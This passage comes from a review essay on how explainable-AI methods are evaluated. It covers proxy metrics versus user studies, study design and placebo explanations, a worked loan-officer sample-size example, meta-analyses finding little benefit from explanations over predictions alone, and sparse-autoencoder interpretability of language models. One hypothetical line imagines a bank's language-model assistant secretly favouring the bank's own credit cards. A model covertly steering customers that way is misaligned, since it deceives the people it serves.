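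The human check also combined all four roles, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 rates explanations as a real manager or developer would. More importantly, the 48 people only gave opinions. Ratings are a weak sign of usefulness, so ratings reproduced by software are at best equally weak. The same limit applies to the scoring system in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2026), which learns to predict which image explanations people prefer. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues propose using the ratings to screen large numbers of explanations and decide which ones to study with people, not to replace user studies.

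### How well does the defence of proxy metrics hold up?

Defenders of proxy metrics can accept most of this evidence and still argue that faithfulness is necessary even if it isn't sufficient, that metrics are an easy way to reject broken methods, and that a proxy is acceptable once user studies have validated it.

The claim that explanations must be faithful is well supported for people who need to know how the model works. In Baer's experiment, nobody predicted the AI's behavior well when the heat maps were badly wrong. An auditor checking for discrimination also needs a faithful explanation, even if an unfaithful one would be easier to use. But faithfulness isn't necessary for every kind of help, since Nguyen's participants often classified images correctly with misplaced heat maps.

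Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, argue for testing the parts of an explanation system separately. They consider user studies invaluable for judging how an explanation is presented in a particular setting, but argue that the underlying technical components need their own validation. I find this convincing. If people do badly with a bar chart explaining a loan decision, a single user study may not reveal whether the attribution was wrong or the bars were confusing. Testing the attribution separately would help find the fault, provided the metric measures faithfulness.

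Current metrics often do not meet that condition. Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits because it scores well, although they call the evidence inconclusive. But the method failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, partly because of the images they used. An auditor should not rely on a method that passes one test of faithfulness and fails another until someone has explained why the results differ.

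*Metrics are an easy way to reject broken methods.* This defence is also reasonable, but it justifies rejecting very bad methods more than ranking good ones. It makes sense to check that a method's explanations depend on the model at all before recruiting participants. The evidence doesn't support choosing one method over another for a slightly better deletion score. Even when Baer and colleagues controlled correctness exactly, they couldn't establish whether people did better with fully correct heat maps than with 85% correct ones.

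Using proxy metrics instead of a user study also saves fairly little money when lay people are suitable participants. Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £600 in total, and Kares and colleagues paid theirs about £1,050. Those figures leave out website fees and the researchers' time, but they are small sums for a research project. Some metrics also take a lot of computation, such as Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. Cost is a better argument for proxy metrics when the participants have to be radiologists or loan officers, or when a developer wants to compare hundreds of versions of a method.

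Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that a proxy is acceptable once user studies have validated it, and I think this is the right condition. For saliency maps, no metric in these experiments meets it. The two best candidates from Kares and colleagues were deletion and the share of highlighting inside the object's box, but neither worked for all three methods. Kares and colleagues also note that Colin's team had found no link between the share of highlighting inside the box and people's performance.

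To validate a metric properly, researchers would choose it and use it to predict how well people will perform with methods not yet tested on users, then run the user study. Correct predictions would justify using the metric for similar explanations, people and tasks. If a metric correctly predicted which heat maps help engineers find faults in an image classifier, it would still need a new test before a bank used it to choose charts for its loan officers.

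## Who takes part in the user studies, and what can such studies show?

Most participants are lay people, and many studies lack the comparisons that would show whether the explanation itself helped. Most of the user studies in the 607 papers that Pičulin and colleagues analysed are unlike real use, and lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. Better design can fix most of these faults, and a bank testing its loan chart could avoid nearly all of them.

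### The participants

Developers are among the main audiences for explanation methods, but they seldom take part in user studies. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 user studies. Some were for novices, who use AI products but know little about them, and others were for "data experts", who use machine learning for analysis or decisions. None were for the people who design the models, even though Mangold and colleagues consider popular methods such as LIME better suited to developers than to end users.

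Some user studies include domain experts, but sometimes only a few. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists a study by Jmoona and colleagues in which nine air traffic controllers assessed how acceptable and usable the explanations were. Das and colleagues recruited three machine-learning experts and 161 non-experts. Even if the nine controllers were a random sample and seven of them approved of an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for approval among all controllers would run from 45% to 94%.

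A small sample can be enough for interviews that explore how experts work, but researchers rarely explain why they chose their sample size. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found that 194 (88%) of 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to 2022 gave no reason for the sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Only 11 of the 220 papers described the work as preliminary or exploratory, which might have excused the lack of a justification.

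Peters and Carman also found that 150 papers (68%) drew conclusions about people or users in general. They counted a paper if it contained even one such sentence. They considered "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations" too broad, but would have accepted "Participants preferred". The 68% therefore partly reflects a habit of writing in the present tense. More worryingly, they found no evidence among the quantitative papers that broader conclusions came with larger samples.

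Even a large sample can consist of the wrong people. A thousand crowdworkers, for example, are poor stand-ins for loan officers. Technical training also matters, because people who have studied computer science may already know how to read feature attributions. Peters and Carman advise researchers to ask participants about that background, even in studies meant only for lay people.

Readers often can't check who took part. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) notes missing details about participants' age, gender and familiarity with AI, as well as unclear procedures and unspecified measures. According to *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, reports of medical studies often leave out what participants saw on screen, where the study took place and what participants earned. Few test whether their results are statistically significant, so their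 conclusions tend to be too optimistic.

### What the participants do

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers with user studies from nine conference series in AI and human-computer interaction. The table shows how many papers the review lists under some of the main measures. A paper can appear in several rows.

| What the researchers measured | Papers out of 97 |
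|---|---|
| Trust | 31 |
| Objective understanding, for example through forward simulation | 25 |
| Understanding as rated by the participants | 22 |
| How well a person performs with the model's help | 20 |
| Detection of undesired behaviour by the model | 15 |
| Satisfaction | 10 |

Only 40 of the 97 papers measured either objective understanding or performance with the model's help, and another 13 looked at undesired behaviour. The remaining 44 relied on other measures, mostly opinions.

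Researchers also tend to invent their own measures. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, found 30 different qualities tested across 73 papers. Only 19 of the papers shared an evaluation framework with another paper in the sample. Kim and colleagues excluded studies with no comparison condition, so the wider literature probably contains weaker designs.

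Satisfaction ratings show what people think of an explanation. Their opinions matter because a loan officer who finds an explanatory chart irritating may ignore it. But ratings alone can support only the claim that people liked the explanation.

Forward simulation can show that an explanation tells people something about how the model behaves. In *CoAX* (2026), each participant had two sessions of ten cases. In sessions with explanations, participants predicted the model's output for each case without an explanation, then saw one and predicted again. Comparing each person's answers with and without explanations removes the effect of differences in ability between people, so a study needs fewer participants. But what participants learn from one explanation can improve their later answers without one. To limit this, the researchers put any session without explanations first.

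**Decision accuracy** is closer to what the bank wants to know. Participants make the real decision with the model's output, and some of them also see an explanation. A higher score with the explanation is evidence of usefulness, but the total can hide how it came about. Suppose the loan model is right about 80 of 100 applicants:

| | Score alone | Score and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that officers follow, out of 80 | 68 | 78 |
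| Wrong recommendations that officers overrule, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 82 |

The chart raises accuracy by four points, but officers catch only four of the model's mistakes instead of ten. The whole gain comes from officers following the model more often, and a persuasive chart with no information in it could have had the same effect. If the model later got worse, the chart could lower accuracy. Researchers should therefore report results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

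**Error detection** suits developers and auditors. Researchers plant a known fault, such as the mislabelled wedding loans, and see whether people find it more often with an explanation. Some of the models have to be sound, because otherwise a developer who always answers "faulty" gets a perfect score. Even a good result may not carry over to natural faults, which can be subtler than planted ones and which nobody has told the developer to look for.

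**Field tests** study people using the explanation in their ordinary work. A bank could give the chart to half its officers, chosen at random, and follow the loans they approve. This would be the strongest evidence that the chart helps in practice, because the officers would have their usual workload, deadlines and managers. However, the bank would have to wait a long time for defaults, and it would not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

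Some studies take place outside the laboratory but not in a workplace. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three studies of AI-assisted mushroom hunting, one of which took place at a science and art festival. A festival brings in people who would not sign up for a laboratory study, but they may judge a mushroom less carefully than someone who plans to eat it.

### Placebo explanations

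A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but gives the reader no useful information about the decision. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) says such explanations often restate known facts or tautologies. For a refused loan, a placebo might read "The model estimated this applicant's risk from the details in the application."

Researchers need placebos because adding any explanation changes several things at once. The officer has more to read, so she may slow down and notice something in the application itself. The screen looks more professional, and she may guess that the researchers hope the chart will help. If she then does better than officers who saw no explanation, the chart's content may not be the reason. Shymanski and colleagues expect almost any explanation that isn't obviously false to raise satisfaction compared with none, and they propose replacing "no explanation" as the standard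 baseline.

A placebo can't replace the group that sees only the model's score, however. Researchers sometimes use random bars as a placebo, and random bars can mislead people. A real chart could then beat the placebo without helping anyone. With both comparisons, researchers can tell these cases apart:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The real chart beats both the placebo and the score alone | The chart's content helps |
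| The real chart and the placebo do equally well, and both beat the score alone | Having something extra to read helps, whatever its content |
| The real chart and the score alone do equally well, and both beat the placebo | The placebo misled people, and the real chart added nothing |

Even a chart that passes both comparisons may help less than other information shown in its place. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes research on matching peer reviewers to papers, in which the team compared model explanations with no explanation and with a simple alternative. The alternative, which highlighted similar passages in the submitted paper and the reviewer's profile, did best, although it didn't explain a model. A bank could similarly test its chart against a plain summary of the applicant's repayment history.

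### A study with loan officers

The bank claims that the chart helps loan officers lose less money. An adequate test would recruit practising officers, preferably from several banks, and give them old applications that have known outcomes and were not used to train the model. The share of defaults among these applications should match the real default rate.

Each officer would first decide 40 applications with the model's score but no chart. This gives a baseline for her ability. The researchers would then assign her at random to one of three groups for another 60 applications:

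- the score alone
- the score and the real chart
- the score and a placebo of about the same size, such as a diagram of the applicant's own figures with no information about their influence on the model.

Every officer would get her own random sample of applications, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual loans. A fourth group with no score would show what the model contributes. The bank can leave this group out if it already uses the model and only wants to test the chart.

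The main outcome would be percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that an officer loses through wrong decisions on the 60 applications. The researchers should publicly commit to this measure before they start, because a team with ten outcomes will often find one that favours the chart. They should also record how long officers take and how often they overrule the model when it is wrong.

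The researchers can also calculate how much the bank would lose on the same loans if it followed the model automatically, which requires no more participants. If officers with the chart lose more than that, they are not improving on the model, though the chart may still help when an officer has to make the decision.

The number of officers depends on how small a benefit the bank wants to detect and how much officers vary:

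officers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − r²) / difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a real one. Peters and Carman describe both values as conventional. SD is the standard deviation of regret between officers, and r is the correlation between an officer's regret in the baseline round and in the main round.

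Suppose the smallest benefit worth having is 2 percentage points of regret, the standard deviation is 4 points and the correlation is 0.5. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 16 × 0.75 / 4, or about 47, which the researchers would round up to 48 officers per group.

Forty-eight officers per group is enough for one comparison, but the bank needs the chart to beat both the score alone and the placebo. The chance of detecting both differences with groups of that size is only about 69%, assuming the placebo has no effect. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 60 officers per group, or 180 in all.

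These inputs are invented, and the number of officers needed depends heavily on them. If a one-point benefit were worth detecting, the study would need four times as many officers. If the standard deviation were 6 points instead of 4, it would need a little over twice as many. The researchers should therefore run a small pilot first to estimate the standard deviation and the correlation.

A study with 60 officers per group would be informative even if the chart didn't help. With no observed difference between the groups, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.2 points either way, which would rule out the two-point benefit. A study with 12 per group could not rule it out, because its interval would be more than twice as wide.

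### Objections to user studies

Some researchers worry that user studies reward explanations that are simple or match what people expect. This worry is justified when participants rate the explanations, because a loan officer may well prefer a chart that matches her expectations even if the model used other factors. The problem is less serious when the study measures how well participants perform a task, because an appealing but wrong chart should lead to poor performance, at least if the test includes cases where the model behaves unexpectedly.

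Even so, a half-hour study can't fairly test an explanation that takes a day to learn. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports that people with little mental effort to spare engage less with complex explanations. A simpler chart may be better for the bank's officers if they have two minutes per application, but a study of an auditor who has a month should train her properly before testing her.

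Another complaint is that user studies do not separate the quality of an explanation from the quality of the model. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) points out that participants' high accuracy may just coincide with that of a well-trained network. Suppose a network and a participant each distinguish cats from dogs with 90% accuracy, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she always predicts that the network will give the same answer she would, she will be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without knowing anything about the network. The remedy is to use the same model in every condition, include a group that sees no explanations, and choose plenty of cases where the model is wrong.

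Critics also say that results from user studies don't replicate. Few teams have tried to repeat one, so the failure rate is unknown, but there are good reasons to expect failures. Some reports leave out the procedure, which makes the study impossible to repeat, and small samples exaggerate the effects they find. In the loan example, a study with 12 officers per group would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a true benefit of 2 points. A measured benefit would have to be at least 2.8 points to be statistically significant, so any benefit the study detected would be overstated by about 40% or more. These problems are a reason to run larger studies and publish the materials, but not to prefer proxy metrics, which may be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

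An explanation method may not be ready to test with the people it is meant to help. Testing an early prototype on 180 loan officers would waste their time, and a poor result might lead researchers to abandon an idea that needed only a clearer display. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations* recommends successive studies, as in medicine, where small trials come before large ones. *CoAX* took a similar approach, with an early study of how people reason with explanations and a later test of what the researchers had built. This approach works as long as researchers claim no more than their evidence supports at each stage. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) compares an untested explanation method to a drug that has not gone through trials. A team can publish a promising compound before trials, but it can't yet claim that the compound cures anyone.

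The objection with the most direct evidence is that user studies take too much time and money, though this applies mainly to studies with experts. The researchers writing for AIhub ran studies with real users on real tasks, found them time-consuming and called for more efficient ways to evaluate explanations. In the loan example, an officer would need five hours to review 100 applications at three minutes each. At $60 an hour, a study with 180 officers would cost $54,000, and the bank would also lose 900 hours of their work.

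Simulated users could reduce the cost of user studies by eliminating weak explanations first. The Sim2Real researchers built a pipeline for this. In their validation study, it accurately predicted which explanations real users preferred in three tasks, but not how well those users would perform.

### Why do machine-learning researchers run so few?

There is good evidence that user studies are rare at machine-learning conferences, but much less evidence of why. Most of the proposed reasons come from researchers' own experience.

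The AIhub account is first-hand evidence that tests with real users take a lot of time, but it doesn't show that lack of time stops other teams from running them. Money alone can't explain why so few papers include even a study with lay people, because payments to participants can be modest, as in the line-chart experiment. Researchers' time might explain it, since they have to design the task, obtain ethical approval and analyse the results, often before a conference deadline.

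*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations* blames publishing culture, which it says discourages large studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers offer nothing new. Pičulin and colleagues want the AI community to give more credit to high-quality user studies. Both are informed opinions from people who work in the field. To test them, someone could compare reviewers' scores for otherwise similar papers with and without a user study, or check whether studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

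Some indirect evidence fits the idea that incentives matter. *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps, and in 27 of them the study was an addition to a paper about a technical innovation. A team promoting its own method has a reason to stop testing once the results look good. That might encourage small, favourable studies and discourage risky ones, but the 27 papers can't show what their authors intended.

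Limited access to participants is probably another reason that papers omit user studies, as it seems to be in cancer imaging. More speculatively, machine-learning researchers may lack training in experiments with people, fear a negative result, or assume that a good proxy score is enough evidence. A survey of authors who claimed that their methods help people but ran no user study could show which of these reasons are common.

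## When explanations are tested with people, do they help?

People who see an AI's prediction decide only slightly more accurately, on average, when they also see an explanation. In the most careful studies, the gain is too small to distinguish from zero. People do much better with a prediction and an explanation than with no AI, but the prediction probably accounts for most of that improvement.

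These results also help readers judge the many papers that promise to help people but include no user study. A sensible starting point is how similar claims have fared when tested. If nearly every tested explanation had improved decisions, a new one would deserve the benefit of the doubt.

### Better than what?

The size of the benefit depends on what the comparison group sees. Suppose three groups of loan officers judge the same old applications:

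| What the officers see | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application | 70.0% |
| The application and the model's score | 74.3% |
| The application, the score and the chart | 75.2% |

Officers who saw only the score were 4.3 points more accurate than the first group. Adding the chart raised accuracy by another 0.9 points, or about one more correct decision in every 110 applications. A researcher who compares only the first and last groups can truthfully report that "explainable AI" raised accuracy by 5.2 points, even though most of that gain came from the score.

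The numbers are invented, but the two gaps match the latest pooled results, assuming that officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. Researchers who combine experiments usually divide each difference by the standard deviation, because the original studies used different tasks and scales:

standardised difference = (average with explanation − average in comparison group) / standard deviation

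The 5.2-point gap is an effect size of 0.52, and the 0.9-point gap is an effect size of 0.09. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the precise ones. In 2022, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues published an early one, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found 393 records and kept nine articles. To qualify, an experiment had to use a classification task, report average accuracy, assign each condition to a separate group of people, and include a group that worked without AI.

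Schemmer and colleagues found a clear benefit from giving people AI predictions with explanations over giving them no AI, but no significant benefit over giving them the predictions alone. Their abstract mentions the first result well before the second, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the first for evidence that explanations help. They also counted some displays of the AI's confidence as explanations, although a confidence figure doesn't show why the model gave its output.

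*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. It covered three types of explanation: feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. It included only studies in which participants saw the explanation while doing the task and each decision was either right or wrong, and it excluded forward simulation.

Many experiments couldn't show whether explanations help people. Haag rejected 82 reports because they had no suitable control group, about three times as many as he included. He dropped another eight because he couldn't obtain a standard deviation.

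*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Only some of the AI systems gave explanations, so the researchers could compare the gains with and without them.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effects pooled | Standardised difference (95% confidence interval) |
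|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Prediction and explanation against no AI | 33 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Haag, 2026 | Prediction and explanation against no AI | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Prediction and explanation against prediction alone | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2026 | Prediction and explanation against prediction alone | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
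| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | AI with explanations against no AI | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | AI without explanations against no AI | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |

The last two rows are weaker evidence about explanations than the two above them because they partly compare different experiments. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, a real benefit might not show up in the averages. Still, all three teams reached similar conclusions using different methods. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

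A newer result, by contrast, suggests that explanations help. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used language-model agents to find, read and pool experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

That finding is a reason to run experiments on explanations from language models, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain. The gain is measured against people who had no AI, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as a better model or an easier task. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they examined. They also found that smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

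If the effect is real, it may come from the information the explanation gives about the task. A language model's explanation of why a debt-to-income ratio of 45% is dangerous might improve a loan officer's decision, as a good textbook would, even if the model's output depended on something else. That would be useful to the bank but poor evidence for a feature attribution method.

### Room for explanations to help

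Many papers also leave out a comparison with the AI working alone. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The shortfall was 0.35 in the 2026 analysis, although only 171 of its 1,955 effects came with a result for the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When people identified birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

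Explanations are supposed to help people who can't otherwise tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. In the hotel task, people lost four points on balance by overruling the AI, so an explanation that gave them this knowledge could have recovered those points and perhaps added more. The pooled results suggest that explanations have not usually done so.

### Weaker studies report larger benefits

Haag used a standard checklist for randomised trials to assess the 33 studies, and judged that 17 had a low risk of bias, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Common faults included failing to say how participants were assigned to groups and excluding participants after the experiment had begun. Such exclusions can easily distort a result. If officers who find a chart confusing rush through the task, and the researchers remove everyone who finished too quickly, the chart will look better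 than it is.

The benefit over the prediction alone rose with the risk of bias:

| Risk of bias | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Without the four high-risk studies, the pooled benefit falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (−0.01 to 0.15). The claim that explanations add anything to a prediction therefore depends partly on these four studies, which are the weakest.

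The trend is less certain than it looks. Most of it comes from those same four studies, since the low and middle groups barely differ. Haag reports the middle group's effect as significant (p = 0.02), which is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero. When he compared explanations with no AI help, the pattern reversed, and gains were larger in the low-risk studies (0.62) than in those that raised some concerns (0.37). The safest reading is that the average benefit over a prediction alone is between zero and about 0.15.

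An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as 0.09, by the same formula as for the loan officers but without a baseline round. With 50 or 100 people per group, some studies will find a benefit, some will find harm and most will find nothing clear, even if the explanations all work equally well. This accounts for some of the disagreement in the literature, though real differences between tasks matter too.

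Choosing a different type of explanation doesn't seem to help either. The pooled benefit was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. A bank therefore can't assume that its officers would do better if shown similar past applicants than if shown a bar chart of feature attributions.

### Experiments behind the averages

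*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared people making two-choice decisions with no AI, with an AI's prediction, and with both a prediction and an explanation. The predictions tended to help, but the study found no clear added benefit from the explanations.

In one study, the explanations were rules listing the features that were enough to produce the AI's prediction. One task was to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. According to Schemmer and colleagues, people who had the AI's predictions and the rules did worse on this task than people who had no AI.

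In the same meta-analysis, the largest gain over a prediction alone came from an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on a task about type 1 diabetes. Their explanations also used rules, along with examples. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one succeeded, but they suggest that a good result in one setting is weak evidence that explanations will help in another.

Explanations can also change how people think about a task. Haag describes an investment experiment by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) in which feature attributions changed how much weight participants gave each piece of information and sometimes led to worse decisions. Similarly, an officer who repeatedly sees a long bar for debt in the bank's chart might start to overrate debt in applications where it matters little.

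The bank also wants its officers to catch the model's mistakes. Carton, Mei and Resnick studied a similar task in 2020 with a classifier for toxic online comments, and found that highlighting the words behind its decisions did not help people detect its errors.

The two fraud-detection experiments with professional analysts are closer to a bank's situation than any of these tests. The first reported better accuracy, but the second found no evidence of a financial benefit. Haag, like Schemmer and colleagues, pooled accuracy, so even a reliable gain of 0.09 would not show that a bank would lose less money.

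The 2025 experiments described earlier gave mixed results. Consumers in Belton and colleagues' study made worse judgements when given more explanation, while chess players in Shymanski and colleagues' study learned more from informative explanations than from placebos. Haag excluded 19 reports because participants saw no explanation during the task, so his average provides little evidence about explanations as teaching material. A bank that wanted to train new officers with its charts would need separate evidence.

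### How much credit does an untested method deserve?

The average benefit is close to zero, but some explanations may help a lot while others do harm. Haag estimated that about half of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments and the rest is chance. Combined with his confidence interval, this implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. If they follow a bell curve, we can estimate how many explanations help by a given amount.

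| Results used | Explanation lowers accuracy | Raises it by less than 0.2 | Raises it by 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 68 comparisons | 34% | 35% | 31% |
| 63 comparisons, without the five most unusual | 14% | 72% | 14% |

In the loan example, an effect of 0.2 would be two extra correct decisions per 100 applications. According to the table, the chance of a benefit that large is between about one in seven and one in three. An untested claim that explanations improve decisions therefore deserves only a little credit. These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded published figures and several of the 68 comparisons come from the same studies.

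The estimate also assumes that the published tests are representative. If teams don't publish tests that fail, the true success rate is lower. Haag checked for one sign of this, whether less precise studies tend to report larger effects, and found no such tendency. That is mildly reassuring, but the check would miss a team that measured five outcomes and reported only the best one. Publication bias could also make the estimate too low, since a surprising failure of a popular method is publishable too, like the one Carton and colleagues report in their paper's title.

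Untested methods may be better or worse than tested ones. A team that doubts its method has a reason to avoid a user study, which would make untested methods worse on average. But researchers who run careful experiments often choose well-known methods such as LIME and SHAP, and a newer method might improve on them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Researchers could find out by drawing 20 untested methods at random from conference papers and testing each on its intended task.

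The success rate also applies only to the kind of claim the experiments tested, that an explanation helps someone classify cases correctly. It provides very little evidence about whether a method helps developers find faults, auditors detect discrimination, or a refused applicant get her next loan. When a paper makes one of those claims without testing it, readers have much less evidence for judging it.

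Even a small average benefit can be worth having if it takes no extra time or money. At a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year, a gain of 0.9 percentage points would mean about 900 more correct decisions. But reading a chart takes time, and Haag did not include decision time in his analysis. If each chart took 30 seconds, the bank's officers would spend more than 800 hours a year reading charts to get those 900 decisions right.

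### Why do practitioners report more benefit?

People who use explanation methods are much more positive about them than these experiments would suggest. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used such a method. Fifteen (44.1%) said it had helped significantly, 11 (32.4%) said it had helped moderately, and only one said it had not helped at all.

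Few of them had strong evidence for those opinions:

- 15 (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation
- 8 (23.5%) had not checked whether their explanations were correct, including five who assumed so because the explanations matched their expectations
- 4 (11.8%) had run a user study to check correctness.

Of the 34, 26 found the method at least moderately helpful and 15 did not know how to check its explanations, so at least seven people were in both groups. The 11.8% may understate how many had run user studies, because the question was about checking whether explanations were correct, and someone who had tested only their usefulness might not have mentioned it.

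The sample is too small and too unusual to represent the profession. Even if the 34 people had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share who were helped significantly would run from about 29% to 61%. About 71% worked in academia and only 18% in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond.

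A 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse. Some participants in the line-chart experiment were similarly overconfident.

The respondents could still be right, because most of them had goals that the experiments did not test. Their most common goals were understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust (20 people each), followed by debugging and improving models (18). A developer who uses a chart to find the mislabelled wedding loans can reasonably say it helped, but a meta-analysis of classification decisions would not include her success.

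Trust is a less convincing goal because a persuasive chart can increase trust without improving decisions. Claims about debugging are easier to check, since researchers can plant a fault and see whether the charts help developers find it.

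## Is interpretability research on large language models tested for usefulness?

Researchers increasingly test whether interpretability research on large language models is useful, but seldom with a user study. They usually choose a task, such as making a model write about a chosen topic or detecting harmful requests, and compare the new method with a simpler one. In the best-known tests since 2025, the simpler method has usually performed better.

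These tests matter more as the subject of explainability papers changes. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the share of papers mainly about mechanistic interpretability rose at all three conferences:

| Conference | Earlier meeting | Later meeting |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, 2023 and 2024 | 7.9% | 17.3% |
| NeurIPS, 2023 and 2024 | 17.7% | 23.4% |
| ICLR, 2024 and 2025 | 19.6% | 30.1% |

With the three conferences combined, the share rose from about 17% to 25% in a year, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The highest figure is almost four times the lowest, from two years earlier, but that comparison is less reliable because the two figures come from different conferences and the lowest, 7.9%, represents only three papers out of 38.

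Much interpretability research on large language models has a narrow audience. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, reviewed research on explaining language models and found that non-developers are less interested than developers in a model's internal components. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' other survey, 24 had used feature attribution in a recent project and only four had used mechanistic interpretability.

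Suppose the bank runs a customer assistant built on a large language model. An applicant would have little use for an explanation of the model's internal components, but a developer might want to know why the assistant gives bad answers, or to make it mention repayment risks more often. An auditor might want to know whether it secretly favours the bank's own credit cards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

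Many of the tests involve a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates at every layer. In Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 Google model that several of these experiments use, the list has 3,584 numbers.

Reading a language model's internal numbers one at a time reveals little, because a single number may respond to several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is that the model has more concepts than numbers, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many numbers, and these patterns overlap.

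An SAE is a small separate network that tries to pull those patterns apart. It converts each activation into a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original activation from the few entries that are not. Researchers call each entry a feature, though it is a pattern inside the model and not an input such as income. Training penalises both mistakes in rebuilding and the number of active features:

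loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and λ sets the penalty for each extra feature. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used SAEs with about 131,000 features, only about 10 of which were active at a time.

Training an SAE requires no labelled examples, so nobody knows at first what each feature means. Usually, another language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label for it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". A developer can then detect the concept by checking whether the feature is active, or steer the output towards it by increasing the feature's activation while the original model is writing.

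### Why these tests often need no lay participants

To test whether sparse autoencoders help developers steer a model, researchers can score the model's output directly. Asking crowdworkers whether a feature's label seems clear would not test this.

To test an SAE fairly, researchers should compare it with whatever the developer would otherwise use, just as they have to compare the loan chart with the model's score alone. A developer who wants the assistant to mention repayment risks could add an instruction to its prompt. If the instruction works better, she has no reason to use an SAE for that job, even if its features are interesting.

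An evaluation without people is harder to justify when a paper claims that someone will notice a fault by reading the features. Whether they notice it depends on the labels, the display and their own expertise, so researchers have to test the method with developers or auditors, or at least with software that simulates them.

### Steering a model towards a topic

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler ways of steering Gemma 2 models and detecting concepts in text. Its 500 concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half of them containing the concept.

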